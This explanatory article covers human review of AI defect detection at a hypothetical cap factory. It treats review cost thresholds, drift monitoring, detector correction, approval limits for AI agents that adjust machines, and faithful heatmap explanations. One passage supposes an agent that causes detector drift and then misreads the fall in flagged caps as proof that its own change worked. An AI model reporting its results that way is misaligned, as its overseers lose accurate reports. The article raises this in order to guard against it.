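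Real reviewers miss defects. If this one misses 20% of them but never rejects a good cap, a review costs 0.50 + 0.2 × 50*p*, or 0.50 + 10*p*. It is cheaper than passing when *p* is above 0.50/40 = 0.0125, and cheaper than scrapping when *p* is below 1.50/12 = 0.125. The average costs in euros for five caps are:

| Defect probability | Pass | Scrap | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who misses 20% | Cheapest with perfect reviewer | Cheapest with imperfect reviewer |
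|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Review | Review |
| 0.04 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Review | Review |
| 0.30 | 15.00 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 3.50 | Review | Scrap |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9.50 | Scrap | Scrap |

The upper limit falls much more than the lower one rises. Caps with high scores are more often defective, so the reviewer has more chances to miss a defect, and each miss costs 50 euros. A cap with a probability of 0.30 is probably good, but scrapping it is still cheaper than risking that mistake. No cap would be worth reviewing if the reviewer missed more than 74% of defects, or if a perfect reviewer cost more than 1.92 euros per cap.

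Reviewers also reject some good caps. Let *E* be the cost of an escape, *S* the cost of scrapping a good cap, *R* the cost of a review, *m* the share of defects that the reviewer misses and *g* the share of good caps that the reviewer rejects. A review is then worthwhile when

(*R* + *gS*) / ((1 − *m*)*E* + *gS*) < *p* < ((1 − *g*)*S* − *R*) / ((1 − *g*)*S* + *mE*).

If the reviewer in the example also rejects 5% of good caps, the band narrows slightly, to between 0.015 and 0.118. The formula assumes the reviewer misses the same share of defects at every score, which is optimistic if low-scoring defects are the faintest. A plant can estimate *m* by mixing in caps with known defects.

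All of this depends on well-calibrated probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain large errors. Conformal prediction can set the thresholds directly from labelled caps. Each cap gets a list of the labels that its score does not rule out. With 100 known defects and a target of 90%, "defective" stays on the list if the cap scores at least as high as the 91st highest of those defects. Engineers set a similar limit for "good". The system acts on the label if exactly one remains, and sends the cap to a person if both or neither remain.

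Each label needs its own limit. Singh and colleagues found that with a single limit, the lists could contain the right label 90% of the time overall but less than 1% of the time for the rare class. Separate limits raised the rare-class rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets, including one on truck component failures. The 90% target still allows the list to omit "defective" for one defective cap in ten, and it holds only while new caps resemble the ones used to set the limits.

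### When there are too many caps to review

The band may contain 900 caps on a day when inspectors have time for 300. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that reviewing the cases with the largest expected saving costs the least overall. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing a cap at 0.04 saves 1.42 euros compared with scrapping it, while reviewing one at 0.50 saves only 0.50 euros, so inspectors should start with the cap that is probably fine. Uncertainty sampling would put the 0.50 cap first because it selects cases to improve the model, whereas reviews here are meant to avoid costly decisions. The system uses the 0.038 threshold to pass or scrap the caps that inspectors don't review.

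Yu and colleagues tested several review rules on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In their scenario, a missed warm day carried 100 times the penalty of a review, and a false alarm three times. A simple rule based on the model's own confidence sent 31% of days to review and had a total penalty of 0.416 per day, counting one review as 1. A more elaborate estimate combining six signs of uncertainty ranked the model's errors slightly better, but it sent 44% of days to review and had a penalty of 0.567. The result was less clear in a wider comparison of 12 models, where the elaborate estimate beat the simple rule on six. A factory could reasonably start with calibrated probabilities and add complexity only if a trial shows that it lowers the total penalty.

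They also show that a review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases reviewed. In one of their tests, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time, which is demanding for borderline caps. But accuracy counts all errors equally, so a less accurate reviewer can still save money by catching the expensive ones.

Factory evidence for review bands is limited. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) found, using synthetic data, that a model could reduce the risk of bad decisions by leaving a fairly small share of cases undecided. The paper also tried the method on real medical device reports.

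No probability band catches an unfamiliar defect that the model scores confidently but wrongly. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), which covers printing defects on shaver bodies, therefore proposes combining an anomaly detector with a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty. The cap plant could likewise add an anomaly detector and have a person check every cap it flags, whatever the cap's defect probability.

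### Signs that a model is drifting

Drift is a change in products, materials, sensors or conditions after training that makes a model less accurate. A lamp may dim, or a new resin may leave a glossier surface. A customer may start rejecting marks that used to be acceptable, which changes the correct labels even though the photographs look the same.

Engineers can monitor several statistics without labelling any new caps.

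| Statistic | What might change it |
|---|---|
| Share of caps flagged | A dirty lens, a new material or a real increase in defects |
| Distribution of scores | The same causes, sometimes before the number of flagged caps changes much |
| Brightness and sharpness of images | A failing lamp or a camera that has moved |
| Distance from the training images | A new product variant or surface finish |

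A control chart shows whether a day's figure is unusual. The cap detector normally flags 288 of 10,000 caps. If caps are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.0288 × 0.9712), or about 17, so a day more than three standard deviations from the norm, outside 288 ± 51, should be investigated. Defects tend to come in batches, so the real variation is larger, and a plant should set the limits from its own records.

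A slow change can stay inside these limits for weeks. A cumulative sum detects it sooner by adding up each day's excess over the normal figure, minus a small allowance, and resetting to zero whenever the total turns negative. Suppose the allowance is 8 caps and the alarm is set to go off at 85. If the detector starts flagging about 320 caps a day, the sum grows by about 24 a day and triggers the alarm on the fourth day, even though no day exceeded 339.

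The population stability index compares the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one:

PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of caps that used to fall in score bin *i* and *a*ᵢ is the share now. Suppose the bins held 97%, 2% and 1% of caps and now hold 94%, 4% and 2%. The share of suspicious caps has doubled, but the PSI is only 0.02. The usual limits, such as the 0.1 that many analysts use as a first warning, are therefore too lax for rare defects.

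Yu and colleagues built a safeguard based on how far a case lay from the average of the training data, allowing for the normal spread and correlation of the measurements. They set a limit that 5% of the training examples exceeded. For any case beyond it, the system set the model's chance of being wrong to at least 50%, which usually led to a review. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the safeguard flagged every case. Flagging every case gave the lowest cost at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. In a factory, a new lamp could likewise send all 10,000 caps to manual inspection, so the plant needs a plan for handling that workload.

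Rožanec and colleagues proposed a way to monitor calibration without new labels, by comparing the distribution of a model's probabilities with the one an ideally calibrated model would produce. On the shaver logos, the results correlated with ECE at 0.50 to 0.61. This is strong enough to suggest when to check a model but too weak to replace the check, especially because a detector that misses a new defect can still produce an ordinary distribution.

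### Why somebody has to inspect passed caps

These statistics can show that something has changed, but not whether the detector is still accurate. Reviewing the flagged caps cannot establish this either. On a normal day, reviewers find 90 defects among the 288 flagged caps, and the detector misses another 10. Suppose a new resin causes 50 extra defective caps a day and the detector passes them all. Reviewers still find 90 defects among 288 flagged caps, so precision stays at 31%, but recall falls from 90% to 60% and missed defects rise from 10 to 60 a day.

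A random sample of passed caps can reveal this. Inspecting 200 a day takes about ten minutes at three seconds each. Over a five-day week, inspectors would normally find about one defect among the 1,000 caps, but about six with the new resin. If the plant investigates whenever a week's sample contains four or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal weeks and catch the resin problem in the first week about 86% of the time. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every defect.

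A useful extra test is to run a tray of known good and defective caps past the camera at the start of each shift. This can reveal a dim lamp within minutes, but it can't show whether the model misses types of defect that aren't on the tray. Customer returns include new types of defect, but they often arrive months too late.

A plant should decide in advance what happens after an alarm. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC) is guidance for infrastructure operators that US, Australian and other security agencies released in December 2025 (NSA, 2025). It recommends setting fixed performance and safety limits, returning to a system without AI when the AI falls below them, and logging the AI's inputs and outputs. For the cap plant, this could mean manual inspection whenever the weekly sample fails. That works only if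 enough inspectors can still do it, and the guidance warns that reliance on AI can erode manual skills.

### Correcting an anomaly detector without retraining

When a plant finds a problem with a model, it usually has to wait for engineers to collect data, retrain the model and test it. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) propose letting a quality engineer correct the detector directly. Their method works with PatchCore, an anomaly detector that stores examples of what normal parts look like.

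PatchCore uses a ready-made image network to divide each photograph into 784 overlapping patches and describe each patch with 1,536 numbers. It keeps about 1% of the patches from photographs of good parts, chosen to cover the range of normal appearance. This collection is the memory bank. To score a new image *x*, the researchers' version measures the distance *d* from each patch *p* to its nine nearest neighbours in the bank, averages the nine, and takes the highest average in the image:

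*s*(*x*) = max_p (1/9) Σ_m *d*(*p*, *m*)

Here *m* runs over the nine neighbours. A scratch can therefore make a cap suspicious even if the other 783 patches look normal. The system flags an image if its score reaches the 90th percentile for normal images. This threshold would flag about one good cap in ten, or 990 a day in the example plant, so a factory would want a higher one.

A correction works as follows.

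1. The engineer looks at an image that the detector got wrong and says whether the part is normal or defective.
2. If it is normal, the detector raised a false alarm because the bank lacked examples of this appearance. The software adds patches from the image to the bank.
3. A novelty gate decides which patches to add. It accepts a patch only if its distance to the nearest one in the bank is greater than the median for normal patches in the images available for review. If the median is 3, a patch at distance 4 goes in and a patch at distance 2 does not.
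4. If the part is defective, the detector missed it. The software finds the patch in the image that lies furthest from the bank and deletes that patch's five nearest neighbours, so that similar defects should score higher.
5. The detector scores all the images again, and the engineer moves on to the next error.

The researchers tested this on the 15 product categories of MVTec AD. They used 70% of the test images for corrections and measured performance only on the other 30%, because the bank contains patches from each corrected image, which would therefore score very well through memorisation. They repeated this with 20 different splits.

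The most impressive results came from banks built with only ten good samples, as might happen on a new production line. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained bank without corrections. They significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. The area under the ROC curve for six of them was:

| Product | Ten samples | After corrections | Fully trained, uncorrected | Errors reviewed |
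|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 12 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 44 |
| Pill | 0.579 | 0.791 | 0.928 | 77 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | 90 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |

Detection improved greatly for screws, but a detector with an area of 0.671 is still too poor to use on a production line. Corrections also don't remove the need for more data. When the researchers corrected the fully trained banks too, the area reached 0.989 for metal nuts and 0.927 for toothbrushes.

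Fully trained banks benefited less often. Four categories improved significantly, and one, a metal grid, got worse. Without the novelty gate, four categories got significantly worse, because the software kept adding patches that the banks already covered. Scores on the images used for corrections still continued to rise, so an engineer watching only those scores would have thought the detector was improving. A plant therefore needs a separate set of images that nobody uses for corrections.

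Almost all the benefit came from correcting false alarms. On toothbrushes, correcting only false alarms gave the same final result as correcting both kinds of error, while removing patches near missed defects did almost nothing. The software often deleted patches that had not determined the score. When the researchers targeted the patches that had determined it, the area under the curve fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, because those patches also represented normal parts. Adding a second bank of defect examples made results much worse for pills and screws.

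This is a serious limitation for a plant where a missed defect costs 25 times as much as a scrapped good cap. But corrections can help indirectly if they remove enough false alarms for the plant to lower its threshold and catch more defects with the same number of reviews.

Reviewing the errors closest to the threshold first gave no better final results than reviewing them in random order, but on metal nuts it reached those results after four corrections instead of nine.

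The engineer's feedback was simulated using the correct answers from the dataset, so it never contained a mistake. A real engineer who labels a defective part normal could add up to 784 patches to a bank that starts with only 78, though the gate would keep some out. The detector might then accept similar defects. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their best results are the most vulnerable to such errors, and suggest letting engineers escalate a doubtful image without changing the bank.

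The simulation also started with the detector's errors already identified. A real engineer has to separate false alarms from correctly flagged parts, and can find missed defects only by inspecting parts that passed. On the cap line, where 198 of 288 flagged caps are false alarms, an engineer would have to review about 29 flagged caps to find 20 false alarms. The researchers' estimate of 13 to 20 minutes for a typical correction session is therefore optimistic.

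### Move the threshold, correct the bank or retrain?

| | Move the threshold | Correct the memory bank | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | A change in costs or in the defect rate | False alarms caused by unfamiliar normal parts | New defects, changed standards or a shortcut |
| Needs | Recent labelled caps, including some that passed | An editable bank and a reliable reviewer | New labelled images and engineers |
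| Main risk | Fewer errors of one type but more of the other | A defect enters the bank as normal | The new model fails on parts that the old one handled |

Moving the threshold is the quickest option and sometimes the right one. Suppose the defect rate doubles from 1% to 2% but the defects look the same as before. Each cap's odds of being defective roughly double, so a cap that had a 0.005 probability of being defective now has a probability of about 0.01. A plant with a perfect reviewer should now review every cap that the unadjusted model scores at 0.005 or above. Abbas and colleagues cite a method by Vishwakarma and others that uses human feedback to adjust the threshold while guaranteeing a limit on false alarms. But no threshold can separate a good glossy cap from a cracked one if both get the same score.

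Retraining can fix that if the new images show the difference. Unlike bank correction, it also works for detectors without a memory bank. Abbas and colleagues say retraining can take weeks to months in regulated factories, including approval of the new model. Comparing this with a 20-minute correction session is a little unfair, because correcting the bank also changes the detector. A plant that requires an acceptance test after every change would have to run it after a correction too, though it could save time by testing a week's corrections together.

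Some defects need a different detector. For example, one MVTec AD category includes cables with two wires swapped. Every patch looks normal because only the arrangement is wrong, so no correction to individual patches can help.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. On a production line, it might change a machine setting instead of just flagging a cap, so the person supervising it approves actions instead of labels. In an example from the World Economic Forum's *How AI agents are changing manufacturing in the Global South* (2026), containers start to show a faint mark, and the agent connects it with a small rise in line speed after a changeover. It holds the affected batch and tells the operator what to adjust.

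Researchers are giving agents more direct control. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), agents built on large language models operate the modules of a production system. They compare the factory's expected state with its actual state, identify the failed module, and reroute production without a pre-programmed response. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that send commands to the machines through a digital twin. *From Detection to Action* (2026) discusses a more cautious arrangement, where the language model supervises the existing controllers and a simulation evaluates its proposals.

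Industry interest in AI agents is high, but the figures are a poor measure of current use. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an article MIT Technology Review Insights produced in partnership with the industrial software company AVEVA, cites a survey in which 66% of manufacturers were either using agents or planning to. AVEVA's own product chief, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, repetitive tasks. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that physical constraints and strict reliability requirements make it hard to use general-purpose agents directly in factories.

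Approving every action soon becomes impractical. If an agent proposes 40 adjustments an hour and each takes a minute to check, a person spends most of the hour approving them. MIT Technology Review Insights reports that operators can spend less time on individual approvals and more on setting the limits within which the agent may act. The cap plant might use these limits:

| Action | Who decides |
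|---|---|
| Eject one cap | The agent, with an inspector checking a sample of ejected caps |
| Hold a batch | The agent, which informs the shift leader |
| Change the mould temperature by up to 2 °C in total per shift | The agent |
| Make a larger temperature change | A process engineer, before the change |
| Restart a machine after a safety stop | A person only |

The reasoning behind the review band also applies here. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed temperature changes are wrong, and a wrong one ruins 2,000 caps at 2 euros each. The expected loss is 200 euros per change, so a ten-minute check that costs 10 euros is worthwhile even if the engineer catches only half the mistakes. If 5% of batch holds are also wrong, and each wrong one costs 20 euros, the expected loss is 1 euro per hold, so a notification is enough. The temperature limit applies to the whole shift because ten changes of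 0.5 °C could otherwise add up to 5 °C without approval.

With actions, unlike labels, waiting for a person can also do harm. A line that makes 10,000 caps in 16 hours produces about 200 while an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond. The plant needs a safe default for that time, such as setting those caps aside. It also needs to know which actions it can undo. A shift leader can release a batch that the agent held by mistake, but cannot restore a tray of melted caps.

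The engineer needs some evidence that does not come from the agent. If the agent reports that the mould is too cold, a separate temperature sensor can confirm it. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026) describes other systems that check proposed recovery actions against digital twins, knowledge graphs and fixed rules. Its own method keeps the language model out of live control and offers no safety guarantee for actions that a language model generates. A fixed rule can reliably block a temperature above the machine's limit, but a bad action can pass a simulation that leaves out the fault that caused the problem.

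CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They warn that when AI acts on controls directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend using safety limits, readings from other sensors or changes in the machine's state to trigger human intervention. They also want logs to distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what changed a setting.

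Testing an agent and its human approver together is still an open problem. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers agents in businesses generally, treats human review as part of the system under test, with its own errors and costs, and looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target. At the cap plant, such a test would include deliberately bad proposals to see how many the engineer approves. Reliability testing of industrial agents was also a topic at a conference in Beijing in early December 2026, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

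An agent can also cause drift in the detector it relies on. If the agent raises the mould temperature to remove flow lines, the caps may come out glossier and the detector may start missing cracks. The detector would then flag fewer caps, and the agent could treat the drop as a sign that its change had worked. After any such change, inspectors should check more of the passed caps than usual before the agent makes another.

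## Understanding why a model flagged a part

An inspector who reviews a flagged cap has to decide whether the model was right. An explanation, an output that shows what the model's result depended on, can make this easier. The common kinds provide different information:

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly map | Where the part differs from normal parts | Whether the difference matters |
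| Gradient-based heatmap | Which regions raised the "defective" score | What it was about those regions |
| Shapley values | How much each process variable added to the prediction | What to change |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have reversed the decision | Whether the change would work on the real machine |
| Similar past parts | How inspectors judged comparable parts | Which feature made the parts similar |

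### Maps of the image

Anomaly maps are the simplest kind of explanation. PatchCore already calculates how far each image patch is from normal, so the software only has to colour the patches by that distance. The map therefore closely reflects the calculation behind the score. However, a greasy fingerprint may show up as brightly as a crack.

A classifier trained on labelled defects has no such distances to display. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works backwards from the classifier's score. Inside the network, the photograph becomes a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to certain patterns. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight and adds them up:

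α_k = (1/*Z*) Σ_ij ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ_ij

*L*_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k *A*ᵏ_ij)

Here *y* is the "defective" score, *A*ᵏ_ij is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. The weight α_k measures how strongly the score would rise if the values in map *k* rose. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets a heat of 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell with values of 1 and 3 gets −0.4, which the formula changes to zero, so the heat map doesn't show evidence that the cap is good.

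The software then stretches the grid over the photograph. If a 7 by 7 grid covers a 40 mm cap, each cell is almost 6 mm wide, so the heatmap can show roughly where a thin flow line is, but not its exact path.

RISE, another method, needs no access to the inside of the model. It hides random parts of the image, records the model's score each time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The regions that the score depends on end up bright. Running the model once per mask is slow. With 4,000 masks and 5 milliseconds per run, one cap takes 20 seconds, and the day's 288 flagged caps take more than an hour and a half.

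### Dividing a prediction between process variables

Some models predict defects from machine readings instead of photographs. Suppose one predicts flow lines from mould temperature and injection pressure, which are usually 60 °C and 850 bar. Today they are 52 °C and 780 bar. An engineer can run the model on every combination of usual and actual readings (the figures are invented):

| Temperature | Pressure | Predicted probability of a flow line |
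|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 850 bar | 0.02 |
| 52 °C | 850 bar | 0.10 |
| 60 °C | 780 bar | 0.06 |
| 52 °C | 780 bar | 0.40 |

The prediction has risen by 0.38, and the question is how to divide the rise between the two variables. If the temperature changes first, it adds 0.08 and the pressure then adds 0.30. If the pressure changes first, it adds only 0.04 and the temperature adds 0.34. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over the possible orders. Temperature gets (0.08 + 0.34)/2 = 0.21 and pressure gets (0.30 + 0.04)/2 = 0.17, which together make 0.38. For *n* variables the formula is

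φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of variables that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of variables in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the variables in *S* have today's readings and the others have their usual ones. Twenty variables have more than a million combinations, so SHAP, the usual software, often estimates the values from a sample of them. LIME, a common alternative, varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Both methods also work on data other than machine settings. Ahangar and colleagues, for example, included SHAP in a study that covered machine sounds and images.

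Restoring only the temperature would cut the prediction from 0.40 to 0.06, a drop of 0.34, so its Shapley value of 0.21 doesn't measure the improvement that the plant would get by fixing it. Restoring only the pressure would cut the prediction by 0.30. Most of the risk arises when both readings are low together, and Shapley values split this joint effect equally between them without showing that it exists. The values also depend on what counts as "usual", so both would be different if the plant had taken 55 °C as its normal temperature.

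### Counterfactuals and similar parts

A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the model's decision. Suppose the plant raises an alarm when the predicted probability exceeds 0.08. Restoring the temperature alone would clear the alarm, but restoring the pressure alone would not, because the prediction would still be 0.10. This is more useful to an operator than a pair of Shapley values. The software should only consider changes that somebody can make. Otherwise, it may suggest drier weather or a different batch of resin. For a photograph, a counterfactual is a slightly altered image that the model would have passed, such as the same cap without the flow line.

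Retrieval is the most familiar kind of explanation for inspectors because they compare parts all day. The model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software finds the past caps with the closest lists and displays them with the inspectors' verdicts. In the shaver-logo trial, people labelled more accurately with a similar image beside the part than with either kind of heatmap. But the model can match two caps for an irrelevant reason, such as the same glare in both photographs. If even the closest list is very different, the software should report that it has no good match, which may be a sign of a new defect.

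### A convincing heatmap can be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's result depended on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A heatmap centred on a scratch is plausible but unfaithful if the model flagged the cap because of a reflection at the rim. A faithful heatmap can look absurd when the model relies on a shortcut, so engineers use heatmaps to find badly trained models.

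Expert ratings of a heatmap measure only how plausible it looks, and the model may have used something other than the highlighted areas. In *Explainable transformer framework for fast cotton leaf diagnostics and fabric defect detection*, five practitioners, including two textile quality engineers, gave Grad-CAM heatmaps an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how clearly they marked the diseased or defective areas.

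A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. The software removes the hottest pixels first and tracks the probability that the model gives to its original answer. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should drop quickly. For two invented heatmaps of the same cap, the test might look like this:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
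| Heatmap A | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Heatmap B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Heatmap A is more faithful. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank image and adding the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran such tests on wafer maps, which chart the failed chips on a silicon wafer. They trained four kinds of model to recognise defect patterns. Two of these, both convolutional networks, had the same balanced accuracy of about 90%, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps barely correlated with the defect locations (0.04 and 0.02). One network's heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, while the other's usually showed a blob in a lower corner.

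In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left of a wafer whose defects were in the centre. When the researchers instead covered parts of the wafer, they found that the model was sensitive to the centre, so the Grad-CAM explanation was wrong.

The mistake was easy to miss because software usually lays the heatmap over the photograph. The wafer's pattern showed through the fixed blob and made it seem to change with the defect. A plant can avoid this by displaying the heatmaps of 20 different parts without the photographs underneath. If they all look the same, they don't show why the model flagged a particular part.

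The vision transformer was the least accurate of the four models, but its heatmaps, made from the attention weights it uses to pass information between image patches, were more faithful in the deletion test than the other three models' Grad-CAM heatmaps. Its area was 0.21, compared with 0.43 to 0.53 for the others, where lower is better. RISE heatmaps did better still, at about 0.1 for all four models. But when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the models reversed. A supplier who advertises "faithful" heatmaps should therefore state which test they passed. To check the heatmap for a single doubtful cap, an engineer can paste clean surface over the hot region and score the image again. If the score hardly changes, the heatmap is probably misleading.

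### Factory workers with and without heatmaps

The best evidence that explanations help inspectors comes from a study at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 56 workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing component. The results exclude six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board, leaving 48 people with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

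All participants saw a quality score from 0 to 100, and a random half also saw an anomaly heatmap. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong, but not how accurate it was.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
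| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the good boards a person judged correctly and the defective boards they judged correctly. The heatmap raised it by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and raised the share of defects caught by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4), without slowing anybody down.

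The gain came mostly from workers overruling the model less often when it was right. The model's accuracy figures imply that it classified 195 boards correctly and five incorrectly. Workers with only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions on average, compared with about three for workers with the heatmap. The average number of wrong predictions each worker accepted fell only from about 0.7 to 0.2. This drop was statistically significant, but every worker saw the same five misclassified boards, so it is weak evidence that heatmaps generally help people catch a model's mistakes.

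Workers who saw only the model's score did much worse than the model alone. With heatmaps, 73% of workers did better than the model, though the group's average was less than a point above the model's.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays using a weaker model. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, again because the radiologists followed more of the correct predictions. But they overruled slightly fewer of the wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped people recruited online to inspect the circuit boards, raising their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the factory workers'. This suggests that heatmaps helped mainly by showing people where to look, so people needed little knowledge of circuit boards to benefit.

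Defects were also much more common than on a real line, appearing in 14% of the boards. An inspector who sees one defect in a hundred parts may pay less attention to the heatmap, or rely on it more.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A laboratory study of chocolate inspection found the same overall benefit but also a serious drawback. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, had 30 people from a university's participant pool search photographs of 81 chocolate bars for a small fault, such as a hair or an air bubble. A simulated AI first classified the chocolate as faulty or not. In half of the trials with AI, a red box also marked any fault the AI reported. The boxes cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds.

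In one trial in ten, however, the AI correctly reported a fault but the box was around an intact bar. People then missed the real fault more often than they did without a box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the other bars. They seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. The fixed blobs on the wafer maps could mislead an inspector in the same way, because the model was right but the heatmap was wrong. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll extended the work to imperfect chocolate that people may reasonably accept or reject. An explanation might change how strict people are in these cases.

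As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Siemens experiment with factory workers, so recent evidence comes from other tasks. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that heatmaps helped people understand the AI in complex visual tasks. Other studies in the review found that explanations increased mental effort, slowed people down or had no effect on trust. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticize research on predicting how business processes will unfold for mostly testing whether explanations match the model and neglecting whether they improve decisions. They designed an experiment that records people's decisions before and after they see an explanation. A factory could use the same design to test variable scores and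 counterfactuals.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people fact-checked claims that the AI was unsure about. Seeing the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, made them more accurate when the AI was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. A plant could try a similar display by showing an inspector the hot region or three similar caps and hiding the model's verdict until the inspector has decided. Whether this works for caps is unknown, and it would fail if the hot region were in the wrong place.

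### One alarm, three readers

In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue that data scientists can interpret SHAP and LIME scores but that operators can rarely act on them. In their example, a system predicts fatigue from wearable sensors. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, and a dashboard displayed them, but workers and schedulers had no guidance on what to change.

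Pereira and colleagues would prefer an instruction such as "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching". They presumably mean *to* 85 cm, since lowering most benches *by* 85 cm would put them near the floor. Instructions need more checking than scores because a busy operator may simply follow a wrong instruction like this one, while a data scientist who sees an odd score will investigate it.

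The flow-line alarm could look like this for three people at the cap plant:

| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Operator | Machine 3: mould at 52 °C, should be 60 °C. Put all caps made since 14:10 in the hold bin. Check the heater. Call the process engineer before changing the temperature setting. |
| Quality engineer | Machine 3, caps since 14:10: predicted flow-line rate 40%, normally 2%. Mould temperature and injection pressure are both low. Inspect 20 of the held caps before releasing or scrapping the batch. |
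| Data scientist | Prediction 0.40, baseline 0.02. Shapley values: temperature +0.21, pressure +0.17. With temperature restored: 0.06. With pressure restored: 0.10. Only 14 training examples had both readings this low. |

The operator's message omits probabilities and gives a temperature that the operator can check on the machine. The advice to check the heater did not come from the model, which captures only that low temperatures and flow lines tended to occur together. A process engineer has to decide in advance which action each alarm calls for and whether the operator is authorized to take it. The data scientist's message adds that the prediction is based on 14 examples and may therefore be far off.

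*Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes software that identifies the important variables, then varies one of them while holding the rest constant and plots how the prediction changes. From these plots, the researchers derive a range for each setting that they can give to experts on the shop floor. For the cold mould, such a plot might show that the predicted risk falls sharply above 57 °C.

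People seem to like direct instructions. In *Describe or Direct?*, medical imaging students solved staff-scheduling problems with an AI. They strongly preferred explanations that told them what to do over descriptive ones, and trusted the system more when it gave directive explanations. They also noticed some of the system's inaccuracies. But the study was about preference and trust, and an operator may also prefer a clear instruction when it is wrong.

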